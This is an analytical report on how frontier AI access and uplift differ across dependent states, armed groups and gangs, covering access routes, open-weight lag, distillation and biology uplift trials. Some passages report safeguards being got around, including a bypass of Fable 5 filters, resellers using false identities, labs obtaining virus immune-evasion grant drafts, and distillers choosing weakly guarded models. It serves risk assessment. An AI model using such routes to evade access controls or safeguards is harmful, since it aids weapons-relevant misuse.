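# Capability gains from frontier AI for non-frontier states and armed groups

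## What has to be estimated, and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of American and Chinese companies build these models. Everyone else, including governments such as Brazil's and armed groups such as drug cartels, has to buy access to one, borrow it or copy it. Experts disagree about how much more these users can do with a frontier model, and export controls, company safeguards and much military planning depend on the answer.

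### Who builds the models and who does not

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the top laboratories, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. Moonshot and Z.AI are Chinese and the other five are American. The ranking of companies changes quickly as they release new models, but the list of countries is steadier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that frontier systems need, and the cost of keeping up with the leaders at least doubles every year and may rise three-and-a-half-fold. They call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states.

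Dependent states have little else in common. Middle powers such as Britain, India or Brazil have money, universities and professional armed forces. They can usually buy access, but the producer can take it away. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including government users in allied countries. Sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea cannot count on American services. They can turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, or to partners. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a working network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge.

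An armed group is an organised non-state actor that uses violence, such as an insurgency, a terrorist organisation or a cartel. Such groups have many places to operate. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the record begins in 1946. Criminal gangs that make their money from fraud or hacking are a separate case, because they need no territory and few weapons, and they more often face the security staff of a company or hospital than an army.

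### Two rival expectations

Many observers expect frontier AI to help weaker states and armed groups catch up with stronger ones. Trained people are scarce and take years to produce, and they account for much of the gap between what rich and poor states can do. If a model supplies a good part of their knowledge for a few dollars, the actor with the fewest experts should gain the most. There is evidence that models can supply such expertise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Prices are also low. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis put the cost per test task at $0.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the two models scored within three points of each other on its index.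 Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that by renting a capable model, fairly unsophisticated actors can now continuously run work that once needed teams of experienced operators.

The opposite expectation is that AI favours actors who are already strong, because they can make better use of it. Weak actors seldom lack only knowledge. Without materials, money, skilled people and an organisation that can absorb something new, they cannot carry out even a better plan. Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals circulated freely for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, finds that language models make some terrorist work quicker, easier and larger in scale, but finds limited evidence that they significantly enhance operational capability. Broekaert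 and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, object to the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The manuals are a weaker precedent than they look, because readers cannot ask a manual follow-up questions or get advice adapted to what they have at hand. Kempkey and colleagues concede this, and add that a plotter who consults a model avoids the risk of exposure in consulting a person. The levelling case relies heavily on computer intrusion, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. Even there, Woodward and Rogoyski note, the AI-run campaigns so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

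The disagreement is about which input is scarcest for a given actor and task. AI should help weak actors most when the missing input is knowledge, but if it is something else, the gain should go to actors who already have it. Both expectations can therefore hold, for different tasks.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a model, rather than records of attacks, and found no strong correlation between how capable a cyber attacker already was and the proportion by which AI raised its chance of success. Even if that is right, it is weaker evidence than it may seem that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers. If AI doubles every attacker's chance of success, one that succeeded 1 per cent of the time rises to 2 per cent and one that succeeded 20 per cent of the time rises to 40 per cent, so the gap between them also doubles, from 19 to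 38 percentage points.

### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI model and what it would have achieved without it. Organisations use the word differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of their definitions. RAND, an American research institute, means any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) means the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human user. Although the word suggests improvement, a trial can find that uplift is zero, or negative if a model invents results that its user must spend time checking.

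The baseline is what the actor would have used instead, such as a search engine, a hired expert or an older model. Companies choose very different baselines. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends on how much a model helps a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, however, it also considers other public models. It reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a company that refers in its thresholds to "material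 uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools without stating how much uplift is material.

Measuring capability against a baseline fixed in 2021 captures everything AI has added since then, while measuring against whatever is on the market today captures only what one more model adds. The fixed baseline suits estimating how much more dangerous an armed group has become, and the current one suits a government deciding whether to block a particular export. With the current baseline, though, ten releases in a row can add a great deal together even if no single release appears to matter much.

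Web search is no longer a baseline without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a comparison group with ordinary internet access also gets some AI help. People in that group may also use commercial AI tools after hours. Both make the measured uplift smaller than it would be against a group with no AI.

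### Actor, task, baseline and opponent

Researchers mostly measure task uplift, which is uplift on one bounded piece of work in a trial or test. Generals and police chiefs worry about operational capability, which is what an actor can do repeatedly in the real world against an opponent who reacts. Many arguments about AI and armed groups mistakenly use evidence of task uplift to support claims about operational capability.

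Consider the claim that frontier AI gives insurgents better intelligence. It is hard to agree or disagree with it, because it could be true of one group and false of another. A usable version, with invented figures, might read as follows. A group of 300 fighters, two of whom read the army's language, can sort a day of the army's public social media posts in one hour with a frontier model, against six hours with a free translation program, while the army uses a similar model to catch careless posts before they go out. Each part affects the answer:

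- If the actor is a state intelligence service with 200 linguists, the five hours saved may hardly matter.
- If the task is to act on what the posts reveal, the reading may never have been what held the group back.
- If the baseline is an open-weight model on a laptop, the saving may come down to minutes.
- If the opponent does not screen its posts, the group keeps the whole gain.

The trial guidelines include a sentence template that covers part of what an estimate has to specify. A well-scoped finding should fit the template, which has blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its margin of error, the comparison condition and the period of study, followed by a limit on how far the result generalizes. A claim that does not fit usually goes beyond its evidence. The template has no blank for an opponent, because a trial normally has none, so anyone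 judging a military or criminal gain has to add one.

An estimate also has to specify the actor, because a model could meet a threshold defined for one actor but not a threshold defined for another. OpenAI's novice is a single person with some technical background. A threshold that Anthropic added to its safety policy in March 2025, and has since superseded, concerned models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

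Relative gain is an actor's gain minus the gain its opponents make from the same technology. Opponents do gain. Google cites the prospect of automated cyber-defence as a reason not to guard models with strong hacking skills even more tightly. Byman and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expect AI to lower barriers to extremist propaganda, recruitment and planning while also strengthening counter-terrorism tools. How much a particular opponent gains is a separate question. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that frontier systems may already be finding security flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

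### Attempts, success and severity

For acts that an actor either carries out or fails to carry out, such as an attack, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often anyone tries, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm a successful attempt does. If the attempt rate is per year, the product of the three is expected harm per year.

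In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) further split the attempt rate into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, and split success into the steps an attack requires, each with its own probability. Splitting success into steps explains why a large gain on one task can produce a small overall gain. If four independent steps each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. A model that makes one step certain to succeed raises this to 12.5 per cent, and any further increase has to come from the other steps.

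AI could in principle change any of the three factors. Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely each is to rise for catastrophic terrorism. They use the graded terms of British intelligence assessments, in which "a realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 75.

| Pathway, as judged by Kempkey and colleagues | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises |
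|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted planning, near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| AI-assisted planning, as AI advances | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| Skills carried out of war zones, near term | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Skills carried out of war zones, as AI advances | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI-enabled coordination between groups, in future | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

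Severity comes last in most rows because planning help does not acquire materials, build anything or get it past a guard. The table has war-zone rows because downloaded tools do not come with the practical skill of using them under fire. People carry that skill from one conflict to another, and so far human skill has moved this way but AI has not. The grades show only direction, so "likely" means that the factor will probably go up, possibly by very little. They also assume that the groups obtain sufficiently capable models.

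The factors can move in opposite directions, which is a good reason to estimate them separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models cyber attacks at several levels of difficulty, assumes that AI draws less skilled people into the hardest kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten expert attempts a year succeed 20 per cent of the time, giving two successes. AI then brings in forty amateur attempts that succeed 2 per cent of the time, giving 0.8 more. The average success rate falls from 20 per cent to under 6, but the number of successful attacks rises by 40 per cent. The paper also cautions that if attacks come to run at machine speed, the number of attempts may depend on what the models can do and hardly at all on how many people want to attack.

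The formula suits some gains better than others. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse effects that build up over time. A dependent state gains capability when its officers write better plans or its engineers design a missile part sooner, but these gains involve no single attempt to count. The assessor needs to measure the result differently, such as by time, cost or output, and to define the baseline and opponent just as carefully.

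### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A criminal gang tries to break into the networks of mid-sized companies. It succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts using web search alone. It would succeed in 5 per cent with a free open-weight model and 6 per cent with a frontier model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* expresses uplift of this kind as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability at baseline. The frontier model's uplift is 6 ÷ 2, or threefold, against web search and 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2-fold, against the open-weight model. Both figures are correct, so people could describe the same gang's success as tripled or as raised by a fifth, depending on the baseline they choose. The current baseline, the open-weight model, also shows that a ban keeping the frontier model from the gang would remove one of the four percentage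 points that AI has added. Ratios need the underlying rates beside them, since a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent is also threefold.

Now the companies adopt AI too. They find and repair weaknesses sooner, and every kind of attempt succeeds half as often as it did.

| What the gang uses | Success, defenders unchanged | Success, defenders improved |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 1% |
| Open-weight model | 5% | 2.5% |
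| Frontier model | 6% | 3% |

The gang's own gain was four percentage points, as AI raised its success rate from 2 to 6 per cent. The defenders cut that rate to 3 per cent, so the relative gain is one point, measured from the 2 per cent rate before either side had AI. If the defenders had cut the rate by two-thirds, the relative gain would have been zero. If they had cut it by three-quarters, the gang would have succeeded in 1.5 per cent of its attacks and been worse off than at the start, despite having a far better tool. In general, if the success rate was *p* before AI and would be *q* with AI against an unchanged defender, the defender breaks even by cutting the rate by the fraction 1 − *p*/*q*.

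In the last column, the frontier model still gives a threefold uplift over web search, 3 per cent against 1. A gang that did not use AI would have fallen to 1 per cent. Weak actors can therefore have a strong reason to adopt a technology that leaves them little better off than before.

The number of attempts also affects the result. Suppose the gang used to make ten attempts a year and now makes twenty because the model does most of the work. Expected successes rise from 10 × 2 per cent, or 0.2 a year, to 20 × 3 per cent, or 0.6 a year. If severity stays the same, expected harm triples, although success per attempt rose only by half. To hold harm at its old level, the defenders would have had to cut the success rate by five-sixths.

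### The order of the work

Murray and colleagues work in six steps: choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators such as test scores, use them to estimate how much AI changes each factor, and run a simulation that combines the results into a range. Estimating the risk without AI before estimating uplift matters because an assessor who starts from the model's test scores can easily credit the model with things the actor could already do.

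Someone assessing a single state or armed group can follow a similar order and may be able to stop early, because an actor that cannot get a model gains nothing from it directly.

1. State the claim, naming the actor, the task, the baseline and the opponent.
2. Find out which models the actor can use, and how long after their first appearance at the frontier.
3. Measure the gain on single tasks against the baseline.
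4. List what else the result requires, from materials to training and organisation, and check whether the actor has it.
5. Compare the case with earlier transfers of weapons and technology to similar actors.
6. Weigh the reports of such actors using AI in practice.
7. Estimate the change in attempts, success and severity, subtract what the opponent gains, and give the answer as a range.

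## Finding out which models the actor can use

After stating the claim, an assessor has to find out which models the actor can use. An actor can get access to a model by five routes, and may use several at once. The table lists them roughly in order of the capability they give.

| Route | Who can use it | What it needs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted programme | Organisations the developer picks, if Washington does not object | Vetting and an internet connection | The developer or the US government, at once |
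| Ordinary subscription | Anyone in a country the developer serves | A connection and a means of payment | The developer or the US government, at once |
| Reseller | Anyone who pays the reseller, including in blocked countries | A connection and a reseller still in business | The developer, often only for days |
| Open-weight model | Anyone | AI chips, owned or rented | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
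| Model trained on a stronger model's outputs | The laboratory that trains it, and anyone to whom it offers the result | Mass access to the stronger model, chips and engineers | The developer can stop the copying but cannot withdraw the copy |

### Restricted programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only about fifty organisations access, through its Project Glasswing programme. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, attributes the limit to the model's unprecedented performance. He notes that the model found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of expert testing. Within weeks Anthropic proposed to admit about 120 organisations. The White House blocked the plan, citing national security and limited computing power.

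The limit also shut out friendly and wealthy governments. Germany's central bank called publicly for European access. On 5 May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and could not count on early access to every frontier model. OpenAI vets users in a similar way through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary arrangement under which the US government sees certain models before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria.

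Sanctioned states and armed groups could get access to these models only through theft or a leak, and none seem to have done so yet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes many attempts to copy the abilities of the company's public models but none against the Mythos models.

### Subscriptions and the June directive

An ordinary subscription can give an actor access to a model close to the restricted ones. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. The website gmagazine gives its price as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). A small organisation can afford that, but it cannot control whether the service continues.

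On 12 June, three days after both models were released, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such a control can also apply to a company's internal tools and automated agents if they pass requests to the model.

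The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing special, because older models and China's Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from foreigners, but cut them off from everything else the two models could do. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders mainly have Anthropic's side.

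Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and also stops more harmless requests.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

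The nearly three-week interruption matters more for some tasks than for others. A ministry that depends on a model every day to defend its networks has a capability that another government can suspend. An engineer who needed help with one design lost some time, and could have used an older model meanwhile.

### Resellers

Anthropic does not serve some countries, but resellers sell access to its models there. A reseller opens accounts in bulk, often with false identities or stolen payment details, and sells access to them. Some resellers also save what their customers type and sell the transcripts, so a state laboratory that buys access this way may be revealing its research to others.

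Anthropic's September 2026 report describes state-linked biology laboratories that accessed Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

- In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity, and a military institute was to carry it out. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them with military ties. Anthropic banned the accounts and had the network behind them taken down, but the operator regained access within days.
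- A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had only the weakest class of Claude models. Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.
- A reseller with more than a dozen customers sold one of them access to Opus 5, a much stronger model. In about an hour, the customer used it to draft a complete grant application on how pox viruses evade immunity. The filters let this through because the research aimed to weaken the virus.

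Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic could detect only the efforts on its own service. The cases are good evidence that a regional block does not keep a state laboratory out, but much weaker evidence that the laboratories gained a dangerous ability, and Anthropic does not claim that they did.

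### Open-weight models and the machines they need

A user who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that others can remove its safeguards.

Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. On security tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and China's DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

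These prices are for renting the model from a company that runs it, which again requires a connection and a way to pay. Running the strongest open-weight models oneself is far harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which draws on a report by the software non-profit Mozilla. Mozilla recommends a set-up with 64 or more AI chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

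*Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. An armed group with one good graphics card may therefore be about a year behind, and a well-funded state that buys a rack of chips perhaps a few months behind. The group can shorten its lag by renting computing power, though the supplier may cut it off. Since the weights are public, it can then look for another supplier.

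### Models trained on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a laboratory collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Laboratories do this legitimately with their own models. An armed group would gain little from trying this itself, because it lacks the chips and engineers, but it benefits when a laboratory distils a frontier model and publishes the weights.

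Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026, and gives totals for five.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
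| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The campaigns lasted different lengths of time, so the totals understate how intense some of them were. DeepSeek's averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba's campaign ran for the full three months. All the campaigns Anthropic found used models on general sale.

A model's safeguards do not carry over to a copy, but they can limit what a laboratory collects from the model to make one. Z.AI first tried to extract hacking skill from Fable 5, then gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

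How much the copying helped is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected. But some of the laboratories' exchanges served other purposes, such as grading answers. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, accepts that distillation from Claude contributed to that model but thinks it is far from the whole explanation. Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, and its preliminary score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Stopping distillation would therefore probably only lengthen the lag.

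### The present access lag

The access lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming available to a given actor. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general lag on 3 December 2026. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

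The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 some 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Between releases, the lag grows by a day each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

| Measured by | Date in 2026 | What the test covered | Lag of the best open-weight model |
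|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Short, separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Long simulated network attacks | up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 3 months |

A fair estimate of the lag behind models on sale is about three months for general work and six to seven months for hacking. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier may be longer.

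The lag differs by task partly because some tasks are longer. A small weakness that matters little in a short exercise can stop a model partway through a 32-step plan. When GLM-5.2 stalled in the simulated attack, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Laboratories also concentrate on particular skills. The distillation campaigns mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, so tasks that need other skills may benefit less.

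The tests themselves add uncertainty. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Testers can also disagree about where the lag is longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, whereas Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than overall for other models. An assessor should treat any single figure as uncertain by a couple of months.

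A lag measured in months can also hide a task that the open model cannot do at all. Woodward and Rogoyski report a test on 41 software flaws in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. With those safeguards on, an open-weight model may be ahead on forbidden subjects, because a closed model will answer only some requests.

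### What release adds for each actor

These routes raise the question of how much difference a developer makes by publishing a model's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) addresses this with a mathematical model that treats each kind of user separately. Its central result is that an actor's gain from release equals the AI model's usefulness to that actor multiplied by the chance that the actor would otherwise have had no substitute.

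If the developer keeps the model to itself, each actor looks for one as good by building it, stealing it, buying it through a reseller or waiting for a rival's release. Commey assumes that the actor's chance of success is constant over time, at a rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the actor has several independent routes, λ is the sum of their rates.

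If the developer publishes the weights instead, every actor has the model from the start. Release has therefore raised the actor's chance of having the capability at time *t* from 1 − e^(−λ*t*) to 1, a gain of e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying this by *q*, the model's usefulness to that actor, gives:

added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

For example, a rich state with a rate of 2 a year would find a substitute after six months on average, and a poor group with a rate of 0.5 would take two years. After one year, the state would have a 14 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the group 61 per cent. If the model were equally useful to both, release would add about 4.5 times as much for the group at that point.

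It is unlikely to be equally useful to both, because the state has engineers and laboratories that can act on the answers. The next table sets the usefulness at 5 for the state and 1 for the group. The rates and usefulness values come from one of Commey's examples, in which the actors are an attacker and a defender.

| Time after release | Added for the rich state | Added for the poor group |
|---|---|---|
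| 3 months | 3.03 | 0.88 |
| 1 year | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.37 |

At three months, release adds over three times as much for the state as for the group. Their gains are equal at about thirteen months, and at two years the group has gained four times as much as the state, because the state would almost certainly have found a substitute by then. People who disagree about whether open weights favour the strong or the weak may be considering different lengths of time after release.

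Commey also asks whether releasing a model is good for society. He compares keeping control, giving selected defenders a head start before release, releasing with safeguards, and releasing with minimal restrictions. For release to be worthwhile, its benefit to defenders has to outweigh the harm from what it adds for skilled attackers and casual misusers, as well as the disadvantage of being unable to take the model back. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent and keeping control in 18.3 per cent. The share for keeping control ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent depending on how widely he let the assumptions vary, so the exercise does not settle the policy question.

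The formula for a single actor is more useful to an assessor, although its inputs are uncertain. In Commey's baseline, which he calls illustrative, skilled adversaries wait just over a year for a substitute, much longer than the three-month general lag of December 2026. The formula also assumes that the chance of a substitute becoming available is constant over time. This suits theft better than a rival's release, which reaches everyone on the same day. The multiplication still works if the assessor replaces e^(−λ*t*) with a direct estimate of the chance that the actor has no substitute.

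### When a model exists and when an actor uses it

Commey counts a model as a substitute only if the actor can use it, a condition assessors often miss. He accounts for this with a separate delay between the release of the weights and their effective use. If the poor group needs eighteen months to get the machines and find someone to run them, release adds nothing for it in the first year, although the simple formula gives 0.61.

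A delay for the largest model does not necessarily apply to smaller ones. In 2025, OpenAI published a small model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has. The group could use that model at once, so the assessor should estimate the group's gain from it until the group can run a larger one.

An actor may have access to a model that refuses the task. In May 2026, someone going by a list of Anthropic's models would have wrongly concluded that the bird-flu researcher could get far better help than the weakest Claude models could give. A state may also buy a subscription that its officers never use, so an assessor needs evidence of use, such as accounts, chip purchases or finished work.

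Looking only at formal access can also lead to underestimates. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned the answers as if they came from Kimi. One of those customers, who probably had ties to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and would have told an assessor that the model was Kimi.

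## Measuring the gain on single tasks

Once an assessor knows which models an actor can use, the next step is to measure how much one of them would improve the actor's performance on a particular task. Researchers test this in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Test | What the testers do | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Give some people AI and others only the internet, then compare their work | How much AI helped those people with that task | Whether the gain holds for other people, newer models or real conditions |
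| Model-only test | Give a model the task and score what it produces | What the model can do, and how models compare | Whether a person would get as much out of it |
| Willingness test | Send a model harmful requests and grade the answers | How often the model helps, and how much it gives away | Whether the person could act on the answer |

Uplift trials are the only tests that measure uplift directly, because they include a comparison group of people without AI. But they take months, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear. Assessors therefore rely heavily on willingness tests and on model-only tests, which include most tests of hacking ability.

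### The laboratory trial

In 2024 RAND and OpenAI published early trials of whether language models help people prepare biological attacks. RAND asked small teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave written questions to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was also not statistically significant.

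Neither trial involved laboratory work, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that did. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory.

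Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so refusals had little effect on the result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
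|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four. Participants with AI did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates in this task narrowly missed statistical significance across all participants but was significant among those who attended regularly.

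Because so few people finished the core tasks, the main comparison had limited power to detect a difference. The team had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the results, the team chose to pool all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, the core-task estimate implies a rate of about 9 per cent with AI, with a plausible range of 5 to 16 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence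 that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but it is compatible with both no gain and a doubling.

### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger gain on biology problems that people solve at a computer. The study tested 57 novices in two groups. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and programming experience, typically did one long problem each, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

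Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or to about three and a half times the original rate. The paper's summary describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. A 5 per cent success rate is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gain.

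The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. On a virology troubleshooting test they scored 28 per cent, against 22 per cent for experts and 5 per cent for novices without AI. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33 per cent and novices with AI 25 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not use AI. Much of the written part of the study also relies on the same ten people, so it is better evidence of how AI affects scores on these questions than of how much the gain varies from person to person.

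Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone, since 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure counts people who did not mention a problem while answering test questions, so it is weaker evidence of how a model would respond to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

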